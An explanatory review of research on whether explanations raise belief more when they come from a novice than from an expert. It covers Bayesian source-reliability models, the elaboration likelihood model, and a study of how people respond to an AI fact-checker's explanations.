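Participants in Experiment 5 also rated the experts as far more reliable than the novices, which confirms that they noticed the descriptions. Explanations raised these ratings as well, and the effect again depended on the speaker (p = .001). The novices' ratings rose more than the experts', which narrowed the gap between them. The corresponding interaction in Experiment 4 was not significant (p = .17).

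Tešić and Hahn inferred that perceived reliability mediates more of the explanation's effect when the speaker is an expert. This second interaction counts against that inference, because mediation requires the explanation to change how reliable the speaker seems, and the explanation changed this less for experts.

The explanation raised the novice's perceived reliability about 3.5 times as much as the expert's, but it raised confidence in the novice's claim only 2.2 times as much. The figure for reliability is an estimate from the published t values. Because the groups were nearly equal in size, the gain for novices is proportional to the sum of the t values for the explanation and the interaction, and the gain for experts is proportional to the difference between them. For perceived reliability, the t values were 5.85 and 3.26, which gives 9.11 for novices and 2.59 for experts. The method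 works for confidence, where the t values were 7.99 and 2.97. These give 10.96 for novices and 5.02 for experts, and the ratio of 2.2 matches that of the actual gains, 11.25 and 5.2 points.

If a given rise in perceived reliability adds the same amount of confidence for both speakers, perceived reliability accounts for a larger share of the gain in confidence for novices than for experts, the reverse of Tešić and Hahn's conclusion. Their conclusion would hold only if each additional point of perceived reliability added at least 1.6 times as much confidence for an expert as for a novice. They don't report separate estimates for the two speakers that could settle this. The ratio of 3.5 is also imprecise, because the expert's gain in perceived reliability was small enough that it could be due to chance. The gain in confidence in his claim was too large for that, so the explanation clearly made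 the claim more believable but did not clearly make him seem more reliable.

That pattern makes sense if readers learn about the speaker from his explanation. They already expect a senior researcher to know how the plague ended, but a student who can describe it has evidently studied the subject and may even sound like an expert. Zemla and colleagues found that people rated an explanation higher in quality when they thought an expert had written it, according to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*.

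The same statistics give a rough estimate of how much of the explanation's effect on confidence comes from making the speaker seem more reliable. The estimate further assumes that a speaker's title affects belief only by changing how reliable the speaker seems, and that a rise in perceived reliability has the same effect on belief whatever caused it. In Experiment 5, the title had a much larger effect on perceived reliability than the explanation did (t values of 21.3 and 5.85), but the difference was smaller for confidence (12.44 and 7.99). The rise in perceived reliability due to the explanation would then account for 5.85 / 21.3 × 12.44, or about 3.4, of the explanation's 7.99, which is 43%. The same calculation for Experiment 4 gives 39%.

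Both figures are less than half of the 90% that Tešić and Hahn estimated from Experiment 2. The assumption may be wrong. The true share is even lower if a title also makes a claim more believable in other ways, and higher if people give more weight to reliability that a speaker has demonstrated than to reliability they infer from his job. But these figures come from two experiments that assigned the titles at random, whereas the 90% estimate depends on a correlation between two ratings by the same people. Tešić and Hahn have made their data public, so other researchers could run the missing mediation analysis for novices and experts separately.

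### How far the result extends

In both experiments, an explanation had a smaller effect on confidence when the speaker was an expert, on all five topics. If each topic were equally likely to show a larger effect for experts or for novices, all five would show a larger effect for novices by chance about one time in 32. This is mildly reassuring, but Experiment 5 cannot add to it because it used the same topics. As in Experiment 1, the statistical analysis does not allow for differences between topics, so the small p value is little evidence that the result would hold for a dialogue on mortgages or car repairs. Tešić and Hahn left these differences out because, with only five topics, a model that included them would have had little statistical power.

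Changing the speaker sometimes changed the listener too. The listener, Jimmy, is a fellow student when Dave is in high school and a colleague when Dave is a senior researcher. In the expert version without an explanation, a second expert therefore hears the claim and raises no objection. Readers could take his silence as agreement, which would raise their confidence in the bare claim and leave less room for an explanation to increase it. A schoolmate's silence is weaker evidence for the claim. Jimmy may therefore account for some of the difference in how much explanations raised confidence for the two speakers. A version in which the same uninformed person listens to both would show how much.

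Explanations in these experiments always follow Jimmy's question "How so?", so the experiments measure the combined effect of the question and a good answer. The question may sound like a challenge that the speaker then meets when Jimmy asks a student, but like ordinary interest between two researchers. Testing speakers who volunteer their reasons, or who give an empty answer, would help separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of having an answer. Listeners might even be less confident in the claim after an empty answer than when the speaker says nothing more.

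The novices in these experiments lack expertise, not honesty. An explanation that makes a student's claim more believable might do nothing for a salesman on commission, because a fluent explanation could be part of his sales pitch. Tešić and Hahn point out that a job title changes perceived reliability only indirectly, and suggest telling participants outright that a speaker is reliable or unreliable, as Hahn and colleagues did. Tešić and Hahn also used only explanations that earlier readers had rated as good, and they expect that a poor one could lower confidence. It might lower confidence in an expert's claim more than in a novice's, because readers expect more from an expert. All of the speakers were human characters in a written conversation that participants read but did not join.

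### Competing explanations and replication

*The contributions of explanation simplicity and source expertise* (Harsch and Kendeou, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants evaluated pairs of conflicting explanations. Harsch and Kendeou varied how simple each explanation was, how expert its source was, and how noticeable these features were. Participants also suggested why the sources disagreed and reported how curious they were about the topic. Harsch and Kendeou further examined the role of participants' prior knowledge and trust in science.

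Simplicity is a good feature to test against expertise because the evidence on it is mixed. Several studies that Tešić and Hahn cite found that people prefer simple explanations, but Zemla and colleagues found that people rated complex ones higher, partly because they were more detailed. A reader who likes detail might choose a novice's thorough account over an expert's short one. Harsch and Kendeou's design could reveal such a trade-off, but their conference abstract contains no results, so it neither supports nor weakens the finding about novices and experts yet.

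Even with results, the study would not be a replication, because both sides in it offer an explanation, whereas the interaction in Experiment 5 came from comparing an explanation with no explanation. The study could show whether expertise still matters when explanations compete, and whether readers treat a disagreement differently depending on who is involved. Stadtler, Scharrer and Bromme (2013) provide some earlier evidence on the second question in *How Do Readers Explain the Occurrence of Conflicts in Science Texts?* They found that readers were more likely to blame a conflict on lack of expertise when the authors were lay people. A rival account may therefore remind readers of the doubts about a novice that his explanation had helped to settle.

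As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of Experiment 5. The closest is Experiment 4, which the same researchers ran earlier with the same materials. It makes a fluke less likely, because Tešić and Hahn already had a specific pattern to look for when they recruited the larger sample for Experiment 5. However, Rohrer and Arslan note that claims about interactions seem to replicate less often than other findings, and that interactions in which an effect shrinks without reversing need surprisingly large samples. A useful replication would have at least as many participants as Experiment 5 and many more than five topics.

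## A probability model of claim, explanation and source

Whether an explanation should raise a listener's confidence more when it comes from a student than from a senior researcher depends on how much the listener can learn from it in each case. Philosophers who study testimony have worked out what a rational listener can learn from a claim made without an explanation, and a small addition extends their models to explanations.

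The models use Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For example, a test result that is three times as common among sick people as among healthy people triples the odds that a patient is sick.

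*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two prominent models of this kind. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published one in 2003, and Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed the other. In both models, a listener who hears a claim revises their beliefs about the claim and its source at the same time.

### A source that either knows or guesses

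Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or useless. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source answers at random, so its answer has no connection with the truth. The calculation needs three numbers:

- *h* is the probability that the claim is true, before the source asserts it.
- *r* is the probability that the source is reliable.
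- *a* is the probability that an unreliable source asserts the claim, whether or not it is true.

If the claim is true, a reliable source is certain to assert it and an unreliable one does so with probability a. The total probability of hearing it is then r + a(1 − r). If the claim is false, only an unreliable source asserts it, so the probability is a(1 − r). Bayes' rule combines these into

belief after the claim = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

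Merdes and colleagues print one pair of brackets in this formula in the wrong place. With h and a at 0.5, their printed version would leave belief at 75% even when the listener is certain that the source is reliable, and it should be 100%. Their formula for the source is correct:

reliability after the claim = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

This amounts to multiplying the odds that the source is reliable by h/a. A source therefore gains credibility if the listener finds its claim more probable than a, and loses credibility if the listener finds it less probable than a.

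For example, Merdes and colleagues describe Anna, who sees a remote acquaintance endorse the claim on social media that vaccination causes autism. Suppose she initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true and the acquaintance a 70% chance of being reliable. If a is 0.5, the endorsement should lower her estimate of his reliability to 32% but raise her belief in the claim to 39%. That is a large rise for a social media post, and it occurs because "reliable" here means never wrong, which makes 70% a generous estimate for an acquaintance.

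Bovens and Hartmann simplify by treating an unreliable speaker as if he chose his claims by tossing a coin. This is reasonable because a listener usually knows little about how a stranger goes wrong. She can also represent a partly reliable speaker by being unsure whether he is reliable or choosing at random. The model also assumes that the speaker's reliability doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. This is plausible for a claim about vaccines and autism, but less so for the claim that people suffer from confirmation bias, which, if true, would make human speakers less reliable.

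The rise in belief can depend heavily on a, which Bovens and Hartmann set to 0.5 by default. If h is 0.5 and r is 0.2, belief rises to 60% with this default. It rises to only 56% if an unreliable speaker would assert the claim nine times out of ten, and to 78% if he would do so one time in ten. Dave could have named many causes for the end of the Black Death, so an unreliable Dave might well have picked something other than quarantines. The default of 0.5 is therefore probably too high for a claim like his.

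Some experimental evidence supports the model's treatment of the source. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their opinion of sources that are independent or share a background, and report that the results support Bovens and Hartmann's account.

### Adding an explanation

Bovens and Hartmann's model covers only the claim. Tešić and Hahn suggest adding the explanation as a variable that works partly through the speaker's reliability, and they expect explanations to have more impact when reliability is low. They give no equations and call their suggestions "(plausible) conjectures".

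Two simple additions show what such a conjecture requires. Both are illustrations with invented numbers, and neither comes from Bovens and Hartmann or Tešić and Hahn. With h and a both set to 0.5, belief after the bare claim is (1 + r)/2. If the novice is 20% likely to be reliable and the expert 70%, belief is 60% after the novice's claim and 85% after the expert's.

Suppose the explanation is evidence only about the speaker. Let L be the likelihood ratio, how many times more likely a reliable speaker is than an unreliable one to give an explanation this good. If L is 3, the explanation triples the odds that the speaker is reliable. For the novice, these odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, so r rises from 20% to 43% and belief in the claim from 60% to 71%. For the expert, r rises from 70% to 87.5% and belief from 85% to 94%.

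Now suppose that the explanation is evidence only about the claim, because it supplies a workable mechanism. If it doubles the odds that the claim is true, whoever the speaker is, belief in the claim rises from 60% to 75% when the speaker is the novice and from 85% to 92% when it is the expert.

| Probability that the speaker is reliable (r) | Belief after the bare claim | Belief if the explanation is evidence about the speaker (L = 3) | Odds of the claim multiplied by | Belief if the explanation is evidence about the claim | Odds of the claim multiplied by |
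|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.08 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 0.20 (novice) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.366 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 2.07 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 0.70 (expert) | 0.85 | 0.94 | 2.65 | 0.92 | 2 |

Both additions give the novice a larger gain in percentage points than the expert, as in the experiments. The novice gains 11 points and the expert 9 if the explanation is evidence about the speaker, and 15 and 7 if it is evidence about the claim.

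The additions make very different predictions about speakers whom nobody trusts. When the explanation is evidence about the speaker, the gain is largest at

r = 1 / (1 + √L)

which is about 0.37 when L is 3. The gain there is 13 points, and it shrinks on either side. A listener who is nearly certain that a speaker is worthless remains nearly certain after tripling the odds, so at r = 0.02 the explanation adds only 2 points. An explanation from a speaker with an r below 0.125 adds less than one from the expert, which reverses the pattern in the experiments. But when the explanation is evidence about the claim, the least trusted speaker in the table gains the most, 17 points.

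The position of the peak depends on a and h. If a is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the peak moves down to an r of about 0.10. But if r is the listener's opinion of the speaker after the bare claim, the peak stays in the same place for all values of a and h. If L is 3, the gain is then largest for speakers whom she considers about 37% likely to be reliable. This makes the prediction easier to test, because experiments usually ask about reliability after the speaker has made the claim.

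Experiments 4 and 5 could not have detected a peak because they compared only two kinds of speaker. A test would need at least a third kind, with reliability close to zero. If that speaker's explanation hardly changed belief in the claim, this would suggest that explanations work mainly as evidence about the speaker. A large increase in belief would suggest that listeners judge the mechanism for themselves.

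Tešić and Hahn also suggest that some versions of their model could make a novice with an explanation as convincing as an expert without one. In the illustration, if the explanation were evidence only about the speaker, this would require an L of about 9, meaning that a reliable student would be nine times as likely as an unreliable one to give the explanation. Such an explanation would have to be hard to fake, but even an unreliable student could find a short account of medieval quarantines in an encyclopaedia.

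### Why the odds do not fit

Explanations raised belief by more percentage points for novices than for experts, but this is weak support for either addition, because belief in the expert's claim starts closer to 100% and many models would produce the same pattern. The change in odds is a more demanding test. An explanation should multiply the odds equally for novices and experts if it is evidence about the claim, and by more for experts if it is evidence about the speaker. In Experiment 5, explanations multiplied the odds by 1.58 for novices and 1.27 for experts, which fits neither addition.

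The expert's larger change in odds does not depend on the numbers chosen. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a bare claim multiplies the odds that it is true by

1 + R/a

where R is the odds that the speaker is reliable. An explanation with likelihood ratio L changes this to 1 + LR/a. For an expert, R/a is large compared with 1, so tripling R nearly triples the whole expression. For a novice, R/a is small and the 1 makes up most of the expression, so tripling R makes less difference. As long as L is the same for both speakers, the expert's explanation must therefore have the larger effect on the odds.

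L may differ between the novice and the expert. Imagine that 90% of students who know how the plague ended could give Dave's explanation, but only 30% of those who don't, so that L is 3. Senior researchers are practised at explaining things. Perhaps 90% of those who are right about the plague could give this explanation, and 60% of those who are wrong could give one just as good, so that their L is 1.5. Confidence in the expert's claim then rises by 4 points to 89% with the explanation, instead of reaching 94%. The odds rise by a factor of 1.41, less than the novice's 1.67. The explanation would change the odds more for the novice's claim whenever the expert's L was below about 1.8.

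The averages from Experiment 5 indicate how far apart the two values of L would have to be. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unexplained claim can never lower belief, so h must be less than 49%, the average confidence in novices' unexplained claims. If h is 40%, L is about 2.9 for novices and 1.4 for experts. If h is 30%, L is about 2.0 for novices and 1.3 for experts. These values do not depend on a, and L is higher for novices at every possible h. However, the model can fit almost any pair of gains if L is set separately for each kind of speaker, so these values describe the data without testing the model.

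Ratings of perceived reliability provide some independent support for the expert having a lower L. If L is 3 for both speakers in the illustration, the explanation raises r by 23 points for the novice and 17.5 for the expert, a ratio of 1.3. If L is 1.5 for the expert, r rises by only 8 points for him and the ratio is 2.9. The t values from Experiment 5 imply a ratio of about 3.5, which is imprecise but closer to 2.9 than to 1.3. This comparison assumes that the reliability slider measured r. Participants may instead have used it to rate how often the speaker would be right, which would be higher than r because even a guesser is sometimes right.

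An expert's explanation could also be weaker evidence about the claim, because listeners may already assume that the claim has a workable mechanism. We cannot distinguish this from a smaller L using the averages, and both could be true.

Researchers could ask people directly how likely a well-informed student, an ill-informed student and their senior counterparts would each be to give a particular explanation. The answers would provide an L for each kind of speaker before anyone measured belief in the claim. Hahn and colleagues similarly suggest asking participants to estimate likelihood ratios for arguments, but warn that a scale without an upper limit is awkward to use.

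### Strong and weak arguments

Hahn and colleagues started from a model with the same structure as Bovens and Hartmann's, except that the source passes on evidence for a claim. The listener estimates how likely she would be to hear this report from a reliable source and from an unreliable one, and weights the two estimates by how much she trusts the source. This gives a single likelihood ratio for the source and the argument together. Doubt about the source always brings this ratio closer to 1, and a report with a ratio of 1 gives her no reason to change her confidence in the claim.

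A doubtful source can therefore raise belief in a claim only to a limited degree. Suppose a source is 60% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable source would report the evidence half the time. Even if seeing the evidence firsthand would prove the claim, hearing about it from this source can raise belief from 50% to at most 80%. A more impressive report can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about whether the evidence exists.

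In Experiment 1, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues on four topics. In one, Dave says a drug is safe because one experiment (fifty in some versions) found no side effects. He read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from a dubious address. The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Dave's listener should be. More experiments and a better source both raised the ratings, and the combination of fifty experiments and *Science* raised them by more than the two separate effects added together.

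Here a good source made good content more effective, whereas Tešić and Hahn found the opposite for explanations. The model can account for this difference if explanations depend less on trust than reports of evidence do.

In Experiment 2, which complicates this contrast, 120 students at Cardiff University rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink called Fizz would raise their energy levels, before and after reading a message about it. The message came from either a circular email or an independent consumer watchdog, and its argument was strong (citing ingredients and scientific tests), weak (quoting athletes) or very weak (praising the bubbles and the name).

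The benefit of a better argument depended on both the source and the quality of the argument it replaced. Replacing the very weak message with the weak one significantly increased belief change when the source was the watchdog, but not when it was the email. Replacing the weak message with the strong one significantly increased belief change for the email, but not for the watchdog. In this second comparison, better content helped the less reliable source more, which resembles the result for novices and experts.

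Hahn and colleagues argue that their model allows both patterns. The same proportional change in odds moves belief furthest in the middle of the percentage scale, so a reliable source can make the difference between two arguments larger or smaller, depending on how convincing they are to begin with. A larger gain for novices in percentage points therefore doesn't contradict the multiplicative rule; only a comparison of odds could show a contradiction. Hahn and colleagues could not make that comparison because their 11-point scale was too coarse, but Tešić and Hahn's sliders from 0 to 100% would allow it.

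Experiment 2 is fairly weak evidence for the details of the model. Each group contained only 20 people, and the published value for the interaction (F = 16.16) does not match the comparisons that follow it, which imply 6.16, though either value would be statistically significant. The messages may also have undermined the descriptions of their sources. A watchdog sounds less credible when it reports feeling able to climb Everest after a fizzy drink, and the strong message describes independent tests that might impress readers even in a circular email.

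The results did show some sign of the predicted ceiling. After the strong message from the watchdog, belief averaged 7.6 out of 10, the highest in any group with a reliable source. Readers may have had lingering doubts about the watchdog or been reluctant to use the top of the scale. Hahn and colleagues consider reluctance less likely because they had seen more extreme ratings in similar studies.

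### Sources that are worse than chance

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst possible source is one that guesses. Olsson and Angere allow for sources that are wrong more often than a guesser would be. Angere (2010), in *Knowledge in a Social Network*, defines reliability as the probability that a source gives the right answer, from 0 for one that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. A guesser is at 0.5. The listener doesn't know the exact value, so she spreads her belief over the whole range. If m is the average of this distribution, then

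odds after the claim = odds before the claim × m / (1 − m)

If a listener starts with 50% confidence in a claim, their confidence rises to 60% when m is 0.6 and falls to 30% when m is 0.3. It falls because the listener treats the assertion as evidence that the claim is false. Collins and colleagues give the example of a systematic liar: if the liar says your destination is to the left, you should turn right. People do sometimes respond this way. Collins and colleagues found that claims became less convincing once participants learned that an unreliable speaker had made them.

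The effect of an explanation from such a source depends on whether it demonstrates honesty or knowledge. A salesman might say the opposite of the truth whenever he knows it and guess when he doesn't. If the listener thinks he knows the truth 20% of the time, she should be 40% confident in his claim. If he then explains the engine in convincing detail and she raises her estimate of his knowledge to 60%, her confidence in the claim should fall to 20%. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, evidence of reliability can only raise confidence in a claim, because the model does not separate knowing the truth from telling it.

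An explanation that makes the salesman seem more honest would raise the listener's belief in his claim, but perhaps not above its level before he spoke. If m rises from 0.3 to 0.4, her belief after the assertion is 40% instead of 30%, which is still below the 50% at which she started. A study that compared only explained and unexplained claims would measure the 10-point gain but not the overall drop from 50%.

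The listener might also judge the mechanism on its merits. If it doubles the odds of the claim, her belief rises from 30% to 46% even though she still distrusts the salesman. But a dishonest speaker can pick a false claim that he has a good story for. If she suspects this, a workable mechanism should raise her belief less.

Angere's formulas offer another possible reason why experts gain less from explaining. In his model, two speakers with the same average reliability can respond differently to the same evidence, because the listener may be surer about one than about the other. If h is the probability of the claim before the speaker asserts it, the assertion changes m by

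(2h − 1)V / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − m))

where V is the variance of her distribution, a measure of how unsure she is about the speaker. Suppose that the claim is 80% likely and m is 0.6. If V is 0.05, hearing the claim raises m by about 5 points, but if V is 0.01, it raises m by only 1.

The same principle can apply to explanations. Suppose the probability of a good explanation is proportional to the speaker's probability of being right, and the claim starts at 50%. A listener might be unsure how reliable a student is, with an average estimate of 55% and a variance of 0.04. The student's explanation then raises the listener's confidence in the claim from 55% to 62%. If the listener has a firmer opinion of a researcher, with an average of 70% and a variance of 0.01, the researcher's explanation raises confidence from 70% to 71%. The explanation increases the odds more for the student (by a factor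 of 1.35) than for the researcher (1.07), as in the data. With equal variances of 0.03, the two factors would be almost the same. These numbers are again only illustrative, but researchers could test the idea by asking participants how sure they are of each speaker's reliability.

A listener who allows for liars may still fail to recognise one. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who started with an average trust of two thirds and heard ten reports about the same claim. When the source consistently lied, even listeners who followed Olsson and Angere's model failed to discover it. The first false report raises the listener's belief in the false claim from 50% to 67%. The second report matches what she already believes, so it raises her belief to 80% and her trust from 67% to 70%. The reports alone give her no reason to suspect the source, though she could learn that it is unreliable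 if she already knew how often claims of this kind are true.

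## Distrust, scrutiny and the quality of the explanation

In the probability models, a listener always weighs both the message and the speaker. Many social psychologists think instead that people examine some messages closely and barely examine others, and that doubts about the speaker can prompt a closer look. If so, a student's explanation might raise belief more than a professor's, because readers take the professor's word for it but think about the student's reasons.

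The best-known theory of this kind is the *elaboration likelihood model*, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are willing and able to do this follow the "central route", and good arguments persuade them more than poor ones. People who are busy or uninterested follow the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin call relying on expertise in this way the "expertise heuristic".

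In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments and either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers. According to Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a textbook account, the product was a razor, and some students expected to choose one later. Argument quality made more difference to these students, while the endorser made more difference to the others.

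### When doubt makes people read closely

A speaker who stands to benefit from persuading people may not believe what he says, so a listener who wants to be right has to check his arguments. She has less reason to check them when he argues against his own interests. Joseph Priester and Petty tested this idea in a 1995 paper. Its third study, as described in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001), varied the quality of the arguments and whether the speaker took the position people expected of him. Participants trusted the speaker more when he took an unexpected position, and the quality of his arguments then made less difference to their opinions. This drop in scrutiny appeared mainly among people who do not enjoy thinking for its own sake, while those who do enjoy it examined the arguments either way.

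Petty and colleagues replicated the first step, that self-interest lowers trust, in an experiment with 66 students. Some of them read the opening of an essay about which student should receive a scholarship, then rated the writer's trustworthiness on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated him 0.83 when he recommended himself and 1.86 when he recommended another finalist. Even the self-interested writer's rating was above zero, so "distrust" in this research can mean little more than a lack of strong trust.

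Surprise can also make people read closely. Other students in the same experiment read an essay about which group should receive scholarships. A writer who favoured a group he did not belong to surprised them, but they found him no more trustworthy than one who favoured his own group. In a second experiment, 288 students read an article that proposed free tuition for one group of students in exchange for work for the university. The savings would pay for outstanding professors in the strong version of the article, and for paint and shrubbery in the weak version. Students who read the strong version favoured the programme more (5.49 against 4.74 on a nine-point scale), and this difference was larger when the writer argued for a group other than his own.

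A high school student who can explain how the Black Death ended is surprising too. In *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion*, Ziegler, Diehl and Ruther (2002) proposed that people examine a message more closely when its speaker has two characteristics they don't expect to find together. Readers might therefore examine Dave's explanation more closely when he is a student, even if they don't doubt his honesty.

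It is less clear whether doubts about the speaker's knowledge would have the same effect. A listener who suspects a lie has good reason to check the arguments, but one who thinks the speaker is ignorant may decide that they aren't worth her time. Tobin and Raymundo (2009), in *Persuasion by Causal Arguments*, gave people strong or weak arguments about causes, which are close to explanations. The speaker was always an expert on the subject, but had either high or low expertise in causes. When his causal expertise was high, participants processed the arguments carefully, and strong ones persuaded them more than weak ones. If readers respond to Tešić and Hahn's speakers in the same way, they should examine the immunologist's account of vaccines more closely than the subway operator's, and a good explanation should help the immunologist more, but the 2023 experiments found the opposite.

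The elaboration likelihood model does not predict which of these will happen, because it allows a speaker's reputation to affect people in several ways. People may rely on the reputation instead of thinking about the arguments, or it may prompt them to think about the arguments more. It can also bias their thinking when they do think hard, as *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* describes. With so many possible effects, the model is easy to fit to a result after the fact.

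### What a poor explanation should do

If readers examine a novice's explanation more closely than an expert's, a good explanation should raise their confidence in the novice's claim more than in the expert's, as in Experiment 5. A poor explanation should also lower their confidence in the novice's claim more, because readers who trust the expert will not notice how poor the expert's reasons are. Tešić and Hahn used only good explanations, so they tested only the first of these predictions.

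A probability model that fits the result for good explanations can make the opposite prediction for poor ones. In the earlier illustration, 90% of well-informed students and 30% of ill-informed ones could give a good explanation, compared with 90% and 60% of senior researchers. Now suppose that everyone who can't give a good explanation gives a poor one. A poor explanation is then one seventh as likely from a well-informed student as from an ill-informed one (10% against 70%), and one quarter as likely from a well-informed researcher as from an ill-informed one (10% against 40%). With the same starting values as before, belief in the claim would be:

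| Speaker | Bare claim | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 71% (+11) | 52% (−8) |
| Expert | 85% | 89% (+4) | 68% (−17) |

The poor explanation lowers belief in the expert's claim by about twice as many points as belief in the novice's, and it also reduces the odds of the expert's claim by a larger factor. The novice's word had raised belief only from 50% to 60%, so a loss of trust in him can remove at most 10 points, while the expert's word had raised it to 85%, so a loss of trust in him can remove up to 35. Belief in the novice's claim could fall below 50% if readers took his poor explanation as a sign that no good one exists.

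Comparing only strong and weak arguments, as in the tuition experiment, would miss this difference. For both speakers in the table, belief is about 20 points higher after a good explanation than after a poor one. To tell whether good explanations help one speaker more or poor ones hurt him more, researchers also need a group that reads the claim without an explanation.

Such a test also needs a standard of quality that doesn't depend on persuasion. Petty and colleagues classed arguments as strong or weak by whether earlier participants, told to think about them, had mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) discusses the objection that strong arguments, so defined, persuade careful readers more almost by definition. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe therefore called for an independent account of argument quality. An experimenter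 can come close to an independent standard for explanations by removing the mechanism and leaving a sentence that only repeats the claim.

### Explanations that explain nothing

In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested the effect of empty reasons, using a request instead of a claim. An experimenter asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she gave the empty reason that she had to make copies. When she had 20 pages, 24% agreed whether she gave the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed if she said she was in a rush.

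The elaboration likelihood model can explain this if people think about the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them. However, each group had only 15 to 25 people. Letting a stranger use a photocopier is also different from believing her, and people may agree out of politeness without being persuaded of anything.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good, while others were circular and mostly restated the finding. Some versions of each added a remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the reasoning. People without training and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with the remark, especially the circular ones, but experts did not. All three groups still preferred good explanations to circular ones.

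Tešić and Hahn suggest that the irrelevant neuroscience works as a sign of expertise. A writer who mentions the frontal lobes probably knows more about the brain than one who doesn't, so a lay reader has some reason to trust that writer more. In the probability model, the remark would then be evidence about the source. In the elaboration likelihood model, it could be a peripheral cue that persuades people who don't follow the reasoning. Weisberg and colleagues measured how satisfying the explanations were, not how much people believed the findings or trusted a speaker, so their results can't distinguish between these two accounts.

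Telling only some readers that a neuroscientist wrote the explanation would help to test Tešić and Hahn's suggestion that the neuroscience remark works as a sign of expertise. If it does, the remark should add little for those readers and more for readers who know nothing about the writer. An equal benefit in both groups would suggest that readers simply find brain vocabulary satisfying.

### Poor explanations from an AI fact-checker

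*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva et al., 2023) compared good and poor explanations with no explanation. In the study, 300 people in the United States rated ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated AI fact-checker then called each statement true or false, and participants rated the statement again. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

One group saw only the verdicts. A second group also saw poor explanations, which were vague, supported a different conclusion or were about something else, such as cats when the statement was about humans. A third group saw plausible explanations that ChatGPT 3.5 had written to support the verdict, whether or not it was correct. Averaging the published results over the ten statements gives:

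| What participants saw | Moved towards the verdict | Changed sides | Average shift towards the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 58% | 24% | 2.7 points |
| Verdict and poor explanation | 60% | 25% | 2.8 points |
| Verdict and plausible explanation | 69% | 35% | 4.6 points |

Poor explanations moved people about as much as no explanation, even though 42% of the people who received them complained about the quality of the advice. Some readers apparently ignored the explanation but still accepted the verdict.

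The average may hide opposing effects that cancel out. On one statement, the share of people who moved towards the verdict was 12 points lower with a poor explanation than without one, but on another it was 13 points higher. An explanation that supports the opposite conclusion could well put readers off the verdict, while a vague one might reassure them. Sergeeva and colleagues grouped all the poor explanations together, so their overall comparison can't show whether this happened.

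Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation matters much less than getting advice from an AI system at all. The contrast is smaller in the averages, where the verdict alone moved people's ratings by 2.7 points and a plausible explanation added almost 2 more. Even the 2.7 may overstate the verdict's influence, because no group rated the statements twice without advice, and people who see the same question again right after a verdict may feel they should change their answer.

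Plausible explanations also affected the majority's view. On three of the five statements with wrong verdicts, each group's average rating started on the correct side. It stayed there for all three when people saw only the verdict, but moved to the wrong side for one when they also saw poor explanations and for all three when they also saw plausible ones.

After seeing all ten verdicts, participants rated how much they trusted the system. If distrust leads to scrutiny, people with little trust should be persuaded more by a good explanation and put off more by a poor one. Trust should therefore correlate less strongly with movement towards the verdict when explanations are good than when there are none, and more strongly when they are poor. The average correlation was about 0.30 with the verdict alone, 0.27 with poor explanations and 0.16 with plausible ones, so only the prediction about good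 explanations fits. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people rely on the system's reputation when its answer gives them little else to judge. These correlations are weak evidence about scrutiny, though, because poor explanations may already have lowered participants' trust by the time they rated it.

The relative effects of the verdict and the explanation may have changed since they were measured in 2023. The fact-checker was ChatGPT 3.5, which is far behind current models, and participants could not ask it questions. A more capable system might give more persuasive explanations, and people who have used such systems for years may give its verdicts more or less weight.

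### Separating scrutiny from probability

Collins and colleagues argue that the experiment on the imaginary energy drink Fizz counts against the elaboration likelihood model. Readers had no stake in an imaginary drink, so under the model they should have relied mainly on the source. Instead, the source and the arguments both affected their beliefs, and the effect of one depended on the other. This objection is not decisive, because the students in the tuition experiment had no stake in another university's fees either, and a surprising writer was still enough to make them read more closely.

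The Fizz results are mixed. In one comparison, better arguments helped the dubious email more, as one would expect if distrust led to scrutiny. In the other, they helped the watchdog more, which the scrutiny account does not predict.

Lower belief in a distrusted speaker's claim does not by itself show that people scrutinized the claim. When Collins and colleagues revealed that an unreliable speaker had made a claim, ratings of how convincing it was fell by 0.72 points out of 10, even though the speakers gave no arguments to examine.

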